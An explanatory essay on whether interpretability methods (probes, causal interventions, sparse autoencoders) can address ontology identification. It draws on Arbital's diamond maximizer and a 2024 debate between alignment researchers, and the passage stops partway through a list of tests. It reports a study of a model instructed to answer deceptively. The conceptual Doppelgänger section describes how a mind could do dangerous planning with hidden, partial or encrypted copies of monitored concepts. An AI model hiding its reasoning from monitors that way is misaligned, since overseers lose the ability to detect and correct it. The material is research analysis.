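# Can interpretability experiments study ontology identification?

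## What ontology identification is and what interpretability can measure

In AI, an ontology is the set of objects, categories and relations that a mind uses to model the world. A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, for example, while a jeweller's includes carats and cuts. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a mind's model corresponds to a given human concept, or establishing that nothing does. This matters for giving an AI system a goal, because the system can pursue the goal only through its own model of the world, so something in that model has to represent what its designers want. A closely related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report information that it represents internally but leaves out of its answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend,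 disagree about whether experiments on neural networks can be used to study ontology identification at all.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an AI safety website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In the example, someone wants to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems to have a crisp definition, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example also gives the program unlimited computing power, so a vague goal or a slow computer can't explain a failure to make diamonds.

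Two difficulties remain, called unknown substrate and unknown representation. Unknown substrate means that the designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what diamonds are. They can say that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and that protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something unknown. Unknown representation means that even if the designers know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know where in the program's model to look for one.

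Arbital illustrates the representation problem with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about what produces its sensory input and gives most weight to those that have predicted it best. Each hypothesis is a computer program. One program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the surroundings, but its output is a stream of predicted webcam data. The designers can interpret that output because they know what a webcam is, but they have no rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents from its internals. Rewarding the agent for webcam images of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

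To isolate the substrate difficulty, suppose the designers fix the representation by hand. They know atomic physics but no nuclear physics, and they let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the universe is a large system of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent's utility function, the rule that scores possible outcomes, counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This count is well defined in every hypothesis the agent can consider.

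If this agent ran in the actual universe, it would encounter atoms that have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A human who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. The agent could not take it, because none of its hypotheses represents nuclei directly. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the quantum experiments would be that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that imagined computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do as a result, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds.

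A reader's comment on the Arbital page argues that the difficulty is an artefact of the toy example. According to the comment, nobody would define a serious goal by hand in a program's basic vocabulary. A system would learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and it could relearn the concept by the same process after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, and modern AI systems do learn nearly everything they represent. It is a much weaker objection to the problem of unknown representation, because no designer chooses the form a learned concept takes. Anyone who wants to check what the system has learned must first find the concept inside it.

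### Shifts, mismatches and two uses of the term

The atomic agent fails because of an ontological shift, which is a change in the basic concepts a mind uses. Learning that a mine has run out of diamonds adds a belief stated in the old concepts, whereas learning that atoms have parts changes what there is to have beliefs about. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the human example of a devout Christian who loses her faith and still wants to help the poor. She can keep the goal, but she has to restate it in terms of a world that no longer contains what justified it.

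A system's ontology can shift without any discovery of new physics. A realistic system would model an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, moving between the levels rather than modelling the whole aeroplane atom by atom. According to Arbital, such a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. If so, ontology shifts are an ordinary part of learning, and an experimenter could hope to observe one.

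Ontology mismatch occurs when two minds divide the world into different concepts, with no simple one-to-one translation between them. It can also occur between a mind's current concepts and its earlier ones. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons in its nucleus. Its old concept of diamond didn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because that concept didn't distinguish between the two kinds of carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where we could know all the facts about the animal's brain and the question of how much to care would still be open. This limits what any study of a system's internals can establish. An experiment might show that a network has two categories where people had one, but it couldn't show which of the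 two people meant, or ought to have meant, because that is a question about people.

Writers use the term "ontology identification" in two ways. In the narrower sense, which is Arbital's, it means starting with a human concept and looking for its counterpart in the system. In the broader sense, it means starting with the system and listing whatever concepts it has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between research methods. In concept-based interpretability, researchers propose a concept and look for the parts of a network that match it, while in reverse engineering they take the network apart and then ask what each part does. The narrow task depends on the broad one, because showing that nothing in a model corresponds to "diamond" requires something close to a complete list of what the model contains.

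### De Blanc's translation between models

Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc as the first to define the problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc also made the first formal attempt at a solution, for agents whose model of the world is a finite set of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table gives the probability of each sensory signal in each state. The agent has a utility function U over the states of its old model, but now believes that a new model, with different states, is more accurate.

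De Blanc looks for a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by that distribution:

U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over the old states r.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc pairs it with a second map running the other way, and requires that each model can simulate the other. To check this, one translates a state into the other model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the original model predicts. The sensory signals in the two models should also match after translation. A search procedure adjusts both maps to make the total discrepancy small, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution departs from another.

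His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would want.

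The goal in this example is easy to carry over because the agent can see the right end directly. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given full value to the new second square and about half value to the middle one. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the method shows that the designer wanted it. De Blanc calls the procedure ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies.

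The procedure also assumes that the representation is known. Although it ignores how states are labelled and matches the two models purely by structure, it needs every transition table of both models, and nobody has such tables for a large neural network. More recently, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that model the same environment with different internal variables. It gives conditions on those variables under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into the other's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. Researchers would have to examine a given network to find out whether its variables meet these conditions.

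### Looking inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. The input, such as a sentence, is converted to numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Interpretability is the study of what activations represent and how the network uses them. Researchers can record every activation on every input, but they know very little about what the activations mean.

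Each artificial neuron contributes one number to the list. Researchers found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than each standing for one thing as they had hoped. They therefore speak of features, which are patterns in the activations that are taken to stand for one property of the input. These patterns are often directions in the space that the activations span. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold many more features than it has neurons in a layer if only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature among the most significant open questions in the field.

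### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations indicate that a sentence is about diamonds. She collects sentences, labels each one "diamond" or "not diamond", and records the three activations for each. Training then finds one weight per neuron and a constant that together separate the two groups as well as possible, say weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1.

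A new sentence about a diamond mine produces the activations 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The probe's score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is about diamonds. A sentence about bread produces 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, which gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. If the probe does this well on hundreds of sentences outside its training data, the property is linearly decodable from the layer. The three weights also define a direction, which is a candidate for the network's "diamond" feature.

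The researcher has learned that the activations carry information that correlates with her labels, but this could be true for uninteresting reasons. A probe can score well by memorising individual words, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success with the real ones means little. The labels may also coincide with another property. If all her diamond sentences are about expensive objects, a direction for "expensive" will predict the labels too. This is a serious weakness for ontology identification, because a network with no concept of diamond would give the same result if it had a related concept that picked out the same sentences.

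She also hasn't learned whether the network uses the information, because a probe can be accurate even when it reads an activation that doesn't affect the network's output. Setting the first neuron's activation to zero for the sentence about the mine drops the probe's score from 2 to −1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.27. If all later layers ignore that neuron, the network's output does not change.

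### Causal interventions

This is why researchers also change activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They may delete an activation (ablation) or replace it with one recorded on another input (patching). Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If a researcher patches in an activation from "the capital of Italy is" and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation helps carry information about the country. The test can't show how the model represents what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

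How well a probe can decode information from a network's activations does not always match how much the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image networks trained to count objects, in which each patch of the picture has its own activations. In the middle layers, the activations for patches showing objects influenced the network's count, although a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for those patches, but changing them had no effect on the answer. A researcher who looks only where probes succeed may therefore look in the wrong layer. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) expresses a common view, that decodability is necessary for a causal role but not sufficient for one. The middle-layer result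 casts some doubt on whether it is necessary, but does not refute the view, because the probe could still read the count weakly.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and most interventions start from a concept the researcher already has. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing can find only what people were already looking for, and only if they can define it well enough to label data. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x by z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary and nearly all the z's are zero for any one input. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each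 feature and try to name it. This comes closer to ontology identification in the broad sense, though naming the features still depends on human judgement.

These dictionaries can miss most of what a network's activations represent, even when they explain most of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activations, for which the true directions were known. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most frequent.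 When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, so the method can work under favourable conditions. But a dictionary is most likely to miss the concepts that a network rarely uses, and the share of variance explained would not show that they are missing.

The same group then studied real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored about as well on the standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has captured the network's own concepts, though the result does not show that learned features are meaningless.

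A missing feature is even harder to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one. They suggest that a concept may be missing because the dictionary is too small, because its training data is too narrow, or because the model doesn't represent the matter the way people do. Only the last of these is an ontology mismatch, and the missing feature alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

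### Combining the methods

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used probes, a sparse autoencoder and interventions together on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true, and took an existing probe for truth. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe was picking up something the model uses, but also a lot that the model's answer was much less sensitive to.

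They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for the shared features against 8.5 percent for those specific to the probe. The flips did not make the model more truthful. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and only 4 went the other way, which suggests that the shared features supply evidence for answering "True" rather than control whether the model is honest.

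The experiment tests one probe on one model, and any flaws in the autoencoder's dictionary affect its results. Within those limits, it distinguishes between information that a researcher can read from the model and information that the model uses. This was possible because people already have a concept of truth and can label individual statements as true or false.

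## The 2024 exchange over whether experiments can reach the problem

In a 2024 online discussion about the kinds of people that AI safety teams need, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this dependence on familiar concepts makes interpretability research nearly useless for ontology identification. He had warned newcomers that established alignment research, although better funded than theory and easier to make progress in, mostly addresses questions chosen because they are easy to study. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, partly agreed, but thought interpretability still had room for work on the harder parts of alignment, such as ontology identification. Benson-Tilsen answered that ontology identification, as people study it in practice, is "pretty useless". A commenter using the name faul_sname disputed this at length, and neither persuaded the other.

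### The streetlight objection

The objection takes its name from a joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark and searches under a streetlight because he can see there. According to Benson-Tilsen, interpretability researchers search networks for things they already mostly understand. To work out what a powerful mind will do, they would first have to understand things they don't yet have concepts for. Probes don't help because they need labelled examples, and people still have to describe whatever a sparse autoencoder finds in terms they already have.

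Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the philosophy of science to argue that every interpretation of a network rests on assumptions the interpreter brings to it. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The TopK design, which keeps only the largest feature activations for each input, adds the assumption that small activations are rarely important. A network could have a concept that breaks these assumptions, and the autoencoder might show no clear trace of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't treat this as a reason to give up, because they think all observation depends on theory, but they worry about researchers who believe they are assuming nothing.

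In reply to Benson-Tilsen, faul_sname distinguished questions that nobody can study from questions that nobody has studied. They guessed that 100 to 1,000 people work on interpretability as a job and that perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 dabble in it, which leaves many questions open because nobody has picked them. One example was how the features of a network trained on images relate to those of a network trained on text. They would have been very surprised by a perfect one-to-one match, but they knew of no serious attempt to check. On this view, every topic is hard to study until someone develops the tools for it, and researchers should be thinking about which topic to develop tools for next.

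Benson-Tilsen retorted, partly as a joke, that people who try to study the problem empirically always end up doing something else, and that this is itself empirical evidence that it can't be done. This is poor evidence, since researchers who never attempted a question haven't failed at it. The retort also rested on a misunderstanding, because faul_sname meant comparisons between networks and Benson-Tilsen meant interpretability in general. His considered position is that interpretability started with recognisable things and has been slow to move away from them, and that, as far as he can tell, its researchers aren't very worried about that. He added that nothing guarantees the existence of a path that is tractable, gives regular feedback and leads to what matters. The other side accepted this, but thought it would be a poor showing to miss such a path because nobody had looked.

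The reply refutes the general claim that experiments can't study the problem, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular experiment will succeed, since that depends on what the experiment can detect.

### Scoring a network against a human taxonomy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) is a good example of research that starts from human concepts. It presents a way to measure how well a model's categories agree with an existing human taxonomy. The image experiments used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 broader categories such as trees and people.

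When a network classifies a photograph, it gives each class a probability. The researchers add up the probabilities within each category and compare the network's uncertainty at the two levels. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where the v's are the probabilities. Their main score, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy from classes to categories:

M = average over images of [H(classes) − H(categories)].

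Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.37 bits. If all three classes are kinds of tree, the category "trees" receives 100 percent, the entropy falls to zero and the match is 1.37. If the classes belong to three different categories, the entropy doesn't fall and the match is zero. One photograph in the study was an intermediate case, with the probability split between shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. If shark had the 60 percent, the categories would split 60 to 40, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits and a match of 0.40.

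Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small image network that classified 67.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. It had learned some of the human categories. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74 percent of its uncertainty. Many of its other errors did not fit the taxonomy. Nearly half of its decisions settled on a single class or category, but these included only 18 percent of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes came from photographs where its predictions spanned at least four separate concepts. The researchers concluded that the network often grouped things by visual properties such as colour, whereas the taxonomy groups them by biology or use.

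So a study that starts from human categories can still find a disagreement with them. Sometimes the researchers attributed the disagreement to the taxonomy. CIFAR-100, for example, has two vehicle categories because its makers put exactly five classes in every category. In another trial, four medical coding experts used the method to audit hospital records and found many codes for "unspecified" conditions. The World Health Organization had already made its codes more specific in the next edition of its classification.

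However, the score shows only that a network's categories differ from those in the taxonomy, not what the network's categories are. The colour explanation came from people who recognised a familiar property in the results. If the network had grouped photographs by something people don't notice, its errors would probably have looked like random confusion. The method also uses only the network's output probabilities, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same score even if they represented the categories quite differently. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs provide little information when a network is confident and correct, and they suggest examining internal representations instead.

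### Conceptual Doppelgängers

Benson-Tilsen's next objection is that even if researchers found a network's concept of a coffee cup and could see whenever it was active, the network might still think about coffee cups without using that concept. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), he defines a conceptual Doppelgänger of a concept Z as another concept, Z′, that has some of the same functions in the mind but is distinct from Z. He admits that "distinct" is ambiguous. It could mean that the two concepts are physically separate, that the mind uses them in different contexts, or that the mind doesn't treat them as related.

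Before people realised that the morning star and the evening star are the same object, their concepts of the two were Doppelgängers. Another of his examples is a person with a brain injury who says she is blind but can reach straight for the handle of the cup in front of her. She can also say roughly how much a coffee cup holds. Her speech and her hand both depend on an understanding of coffee cups, but the two understandings aren't fully connected. The same thing can happen without an injury. Someone may be able to picture how to undo a stretch of the plane by squashing it, and may also have written a program that inverts matrices. If the program returns an answer that would look absurd as a picture, she may not notice, because she hasn't linked the two ways of thinking.

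These examples matter for safety because researchers who monitor Z for dangerous plans will miss a plan that the system makes with Z′. Benson-Tilsen thinks that they might catch a blatant case, in which a mind uses Z to display harmless thoughts and does its real thinking with an exact copy. The copy would share so much information with Z that a search for related structure could find it. Doppelgängers would be much harder to find if they were partial, encrypted, stored outside the mind, spread thinly across many skills or rebuilt from simpler parts when needed. For example, a system could calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density without ever connecting the calculation to its concept of a cup.

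He also predicts that if designers punish a mind for thinking about X, or remove its concept of X, the mind will tend to form Doppelgängers, because it still has to understand a world that contains X. An experimenter could test this by removing a concept from a network and then continuing to train it.

Ontology identification requires researchers to find what corresponds to "diamond" in a model and to know whether anything else in the model plays the same role. An intervention can show that an activation matters, but not that it is the only one carrying that information. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 54 features linked to truth, 73 percent of the model's answers stayed the same. Other features may have carried the same information, or those answers may never have depended on it.

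Benson-Tilsen later softened this objection slightly, saying that the statement of the eliciting latent knowledge problem does address Doppelgängers, even if no proposed solution does.

### Diasystemic novelty

Benson-Tilsen also accuses empirical work of ignoring diasystemic novelty, his term for new understanding that reorganises a mind's existing concepts. Analogous changes include a change in a language's grammar and a species' change from asexual to sexual reproduction. He contrasts this with endosystemic novelty, which fits in alongside what is already there, like a new word in a language or a new genetic variant in a species. He also allows for new understanding that forms a separate subsystem, like the jargon of a profession, or that barely connects with the rest of the mind, like a first encounter with a foreign language. He treats all four kinds as overlapping regions rather than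 strict categories.

His programming example became important in the exchange. Adding a function to a program is endosystemic, but rewriting the program in a different style can be diasystemic if it reveals structure that the old version obscured. An object-oriented program bundles data with the procedures that act on it, while a functional program passes data through a series of functions. Converting one to the other changes nearly every line. Algebra went through a similar change. Mathematicians once described equations in ordinary sentences, and notation such as x² − x + 1 = 0 changed how they worked on every equation.

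Benson-Tilsen also compares endosystemic novelty to movement along one axis, and diasystemic novelty to movement in a direction with a positive component along many axes. This helps explain why a sparse autoencoder might miss diasystemic novelty. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular axes moves only about 0.03 along each. If a network's new understanding changed 1,000 existing features by such small amounts, a dictionary trained before the change would have no entry for it, and a researcher who checked the features one by one could dismiss every difference as noise. A dictionary trained afterwards might have a suitable feature, but the researcher would still have to work out how the old features relate to the new ones.

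He gives "ontological shift" as another name for diasystemic novelty, but he doubts the usual example, the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics. Most people who learn quantum mechanics go on using everyday physics and Newtonian physics for other purposes, so quantum mechanics is closer to a separate subsystem for them. If a machine learned physics this way, it might keep its old concept of a carbon atom after it discovered nuclei. Its designers would then need to know which of its models it uses when it pursues its goal.

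### Whether the field is moving towards these problems

Another participant in the exchange thought interpretability was already heading towards the problems on Benson-Tilsen's list. They said the Doppelgänger problem is a fairly standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, and that researchers who study how networks change during training would probably run into diasystemic novelty, especially if they focus on sudden changes. Benson-Tilsen had also complained that nobody studies where a mind's creativity comes from. The participant expected the question to come up in research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They conceded that many researchers might settle for quick fixes that hide the problems.

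When Benson-Tilsen asked for results, the participant knew of no clear progress, but their argument was about the field's direction. He replied that leaving the important problems for later amounts to streetlighting. He accepted that work on easier problems can build skills and tools, and can explain odd phenomena that would otherwise distract people later. But he wanted people to distinguish research that addresses a problem now from research that might help with it one day.

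The same disagreement came up when faul_sname asked whether Benson-Tilsen thought the research was irrelevant or merely incomplete. Their example of a useful stepping stone was dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. It led to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a single feature. They compared Benson-Tilsen to someone who plans for the hardest part of a mountain before reaching base camp, even though the parts that look hard from a distance may not be the ones that cause trouble. He answered that the field isn't even trying to climb the mountain, and that one can rule out a line of research without knowing the whole route, by showing that it lacks a property any solution must have.

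This is a reasonable way to argue, and the Doppelgänger problem is a good example of it. A method that finds one carrier of a concept can't show that there are no others, so it can't be a complete solution. But faul_sname has the stronger argument on a narrower point, because finding every carrier still requires a way to find one.

### Whether language models are minds

Benson-Tilsen also objected that interpretability researchers are studying the wrong thing, because large language models are not minds. He agreed with faul_sname that science often advances when someone tries something simple and gets a surprising result, but he thought this helps only if they are looking at the right things. faul_sname replied that a crux might be how far language models do the same sort of thing as human brains, or as the more powerful AI systems of the future. Neither argued the point in detail.

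How much this matters depends on what an experiment is for. If researchers want to learn how minds in general store concepts, they may learn very little from studying language models. If they want to test a method, a failure is informative even if Benson-Tilsen is right about minds. A method that can't find every carrier of a concept in a small network is unlikely to do so in something more complicated. Success on a small network would be weaker evidence, because the method might still fail on a mind.

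### Theory, introspection and the alien computer

Benson-Tilsen would rather work on theory. When faul_sname asked how he would get feedback on whether a theory was true, he said that humans are the only minds that currently exist and that introspection gives us the best access to them. By introspection he means thinking about one's own thinking, which includes some kinds of philosophy and mathematics but not meditation. faul_sname replied that introspection is unreliable, because people's memories of how they thought may differ from how they actually thought. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this makes introspection difficult, but said it still provides feedback. He also saw little difference between introspection and a rigorous philosophical argument. faul_sname had little hope for such arguments either, but was glad that some people were trying.

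Benson-Tilsen's case against studying minds through their mechanisms rests on a thought experiment he calls a koan. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. She can read its memory but can't operate it in the normal way, and it is running a program based on an idea no human has ever had. To show how hard her task is, he imagines someone in the same position who has never come across hash tables or anything similar, and whose program uses one.

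A hash table is a way of storing information so that a program can find it without searching. Suppose a program keeps phone numbers in 100 numbered slots. It applies a fixed calculation to the name "Alice" and gets 17, so it stores her phone number in slot 17. To look the number up, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot. If "Bob" also gives 17, the two names collide and the program needs a rule for where to put the second phone number.

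Someone who can see only the memory will find phone numbers scattered in no obvious order. Different data produce different collisions, and the table may occupy another part of the memory the next time the program runs. Some programming languages also change the calculation between runs, so even the same names end up in new places. An expert who knew about hash tables might recognise one, but this observer doesn't know what to look for. Benson-Tilsen contrasts her with Michael Faraday, who could handle magnets and currents directly until he was familiar with how they behaved. Benson-Tilsen thinks her problem remains even if she can read all of the memory and the processor, which is closer to the position of an interpretability researcher.

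Benson-Tilsen concedes that the kind of investigation she attempts in the koan would work in the very long run, and that even a brute-force search through combinations of existing ideas would succeed eventually. He compares it to discovering quantum mechanics by studying football, which would happen only as a side effect of demanding extremely accurate predictions. He claims that there are much faster ways. Slowness could still be fatal in practice if AI systems acquired new concepts faster than people could learn them.

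The comparison also leaves out much of what researchers can do with a neural network. They choose its inputs, change its activations and record what happens. If the observer could do the same with the phone book, she could store the same name twice in one run, then change the phone number, and see that the entry goes to the same slot each time. She would learn that the location depends only on the name, which is a large part of the idea of a hash table. Benson-Tilsen himself says that the ban on normal use is artificial, and that anyone who could use the keyboard and screen should do so.

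Benson-Tilsen's argument about what counts as understanding is stronger. An automated search could produce a program that predicts the next state of the memory perfectly, and the observer might still not know what a hash table is. He suggests that she would better show her understanding by building one from scratch, adapting the idea to another purpose, or explaining it to someone else in a few paragraphs. Accurate prediction is a common standard in interpretability, and a researcher could meet it without being able to do any of these things.

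He advises the observer to program a computer to do something useful instead of staring at the memory. People invented hash tables because they needed them, so she might well invent them too. For minds, he recommends examining and experimenting with one's own thinking. But this advice works only if the idea inside the machine is one that people would eventually find useful. The more often that is true, the less alien AI systems' concepts will be, and the less reason there is to think researchers couldn't recognise them.

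In the exchange he went further than the koan, predicting that interpretability applied to real minds would get some easy results and then stall. He expected new methods to increasingly resemble reflection on one's own thinking, and progress to stop completely once the mind produced concepts that were new to humanity. The koan doesn't support this last prediction, because in it the explorer could eventually learn the alien idea.

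### How alien the concepts might be

One sceptic compared ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Engineers can safely ignore these theorems because the real world is regular enough for learning to work. Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, agreed that ontology identification might also turn out not to be a problem in practice. A system trained in the obvious way to answer questions about what a model knows might simply translate the model's knowledge correctly. But people ignore the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen learning succeed in a great many cases, and Jenner didn't think there was comparable evidence about translating between ontologies. He considered it very scary to rely on the translation being correct without better arguments. His point is a reason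 to run experiments, since such evidence has to come from cases where someone can check the translation.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has suggested that how hard a model is to read depends on how capable it is. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, reported a curve that Olah had drawn to show this, based on his expectations rather than on measurements. Olah expected weak models to be hard to read because their concepts are confused. He expected models to become easier to read as they approach human ability, because their concepts become clearer and more like ours, and then harder again as they pass it and find concepts that people don't have.

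The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the later decline should affect some kinds of concept more than others. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so a more capable system has little reason to abandon them. In physics and mathematics, however, people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones, and an advanced AI system would probably do the same. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised activities. Nobody would have a concept of a pawn without chess, and an AI system may take up activities for which people have no vocabulary. Limits on computation are a reason to keep some familiar concepts, since predicting the path of a cannonball takes far more computation with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics. If this is right, good results on photographs of animals are weak evidence that researchers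 could understand a system that does original physics.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts more precisely. They write C_M for the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H for the set that humans understand. People could learn some of the concepts in C_M but not in C_H with effort and a good explanation. Alien concepts are the ones that nobody could translate into human terms. According to the strong principle of explanatory optimism, humans can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. Under the weak principle, humans can understand most of the important behaviour of these systems.

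Both principles are inspired by computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above a certain level could likewise understand any other of the same class, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as something mechanistic interpretability needs, but they don't argue that it is true, and they leave defining the classes to future work. They think researchers in the field should consider changing direction if someone disproves the weak principle.

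Explanatory optimism is compatible with the koan, because it is about what people could eventually understand and the koan is about how long that would take. The weak principle might also be too weak for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as one way to measure "most". Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in a network's activations and still miss nearly all of the rarer directions. A dangerous plan might depend on one of those directions.

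### Three experiments from the exchange

The participants described three possible experiments. The simplest was to compare an image network with a language network, and researchers have since run versions of it. This comparison could show whether the two networks divide the world differently, which would be direct evidence of an ontology mismatch, but it wouldn't necessarily identify the unmatched concepts.

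The second experiment, which faul_sname suggested, was based on the example of programming styles. Researchers would train a model on simple tasks, such as predicting missing code and finding syntax errors, using both functional and object-oriented programs. They would then train it on a harder task, such as writing instructions for using a library, with object-oriented programs only. The prediction was that the model would be unable to write instructions for functional code. In proposing the test, faul_sname warned that it was probably not quite right, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that it wasn't. It looked to him like a test of whether an ability carries over to new cases.

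That criticism seems correct. The model would have been trained on both styles from the beginning, so nothing in the test would require it to reorganise its concepts. If it failed, it might have learned to write instructions only for the kind of code in its later training. If it succeeded, it might have one concept that covers both styles or two that happen to work equally well. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell whether it has one concept or two, and follow it during training to see whether its concepts changed.

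Benson-Tilsen himself suggested forecasting when an implicit idea will become explicit. His example was a mind that has no explicit understanding of Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating probabilities in the light of evidence, but spends its time on gambling games and predicting simple physical systems, which reward that kind of reasoning. Researchers with access to only some of its internals, or only some periods of its development, would have to notice that Bayesian reasoning was spreading through its activities before the mind understood it explicitly. These restrictions test whether the forecast depends on finding one particular spot. He called this "easy mode" if the researchers already understand Bayesian reasoning. The experiment bears directly on diasystemic novelty, but he didn't necessarily recommend it, since he prefers theory and doubted that such work was worthwhile. faul_sname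 was interested but thought it was too large for a pilot project.

### Four tests for an experiment

The participants' arguments suggest four tests for judging how much of the problem an experiment reaches, though no participant proposed the list.

1. An unfamiliar concept. The people or methods interpreting the network must find a concept that nobody gave them beforehand. This comes from the streetlight objection.
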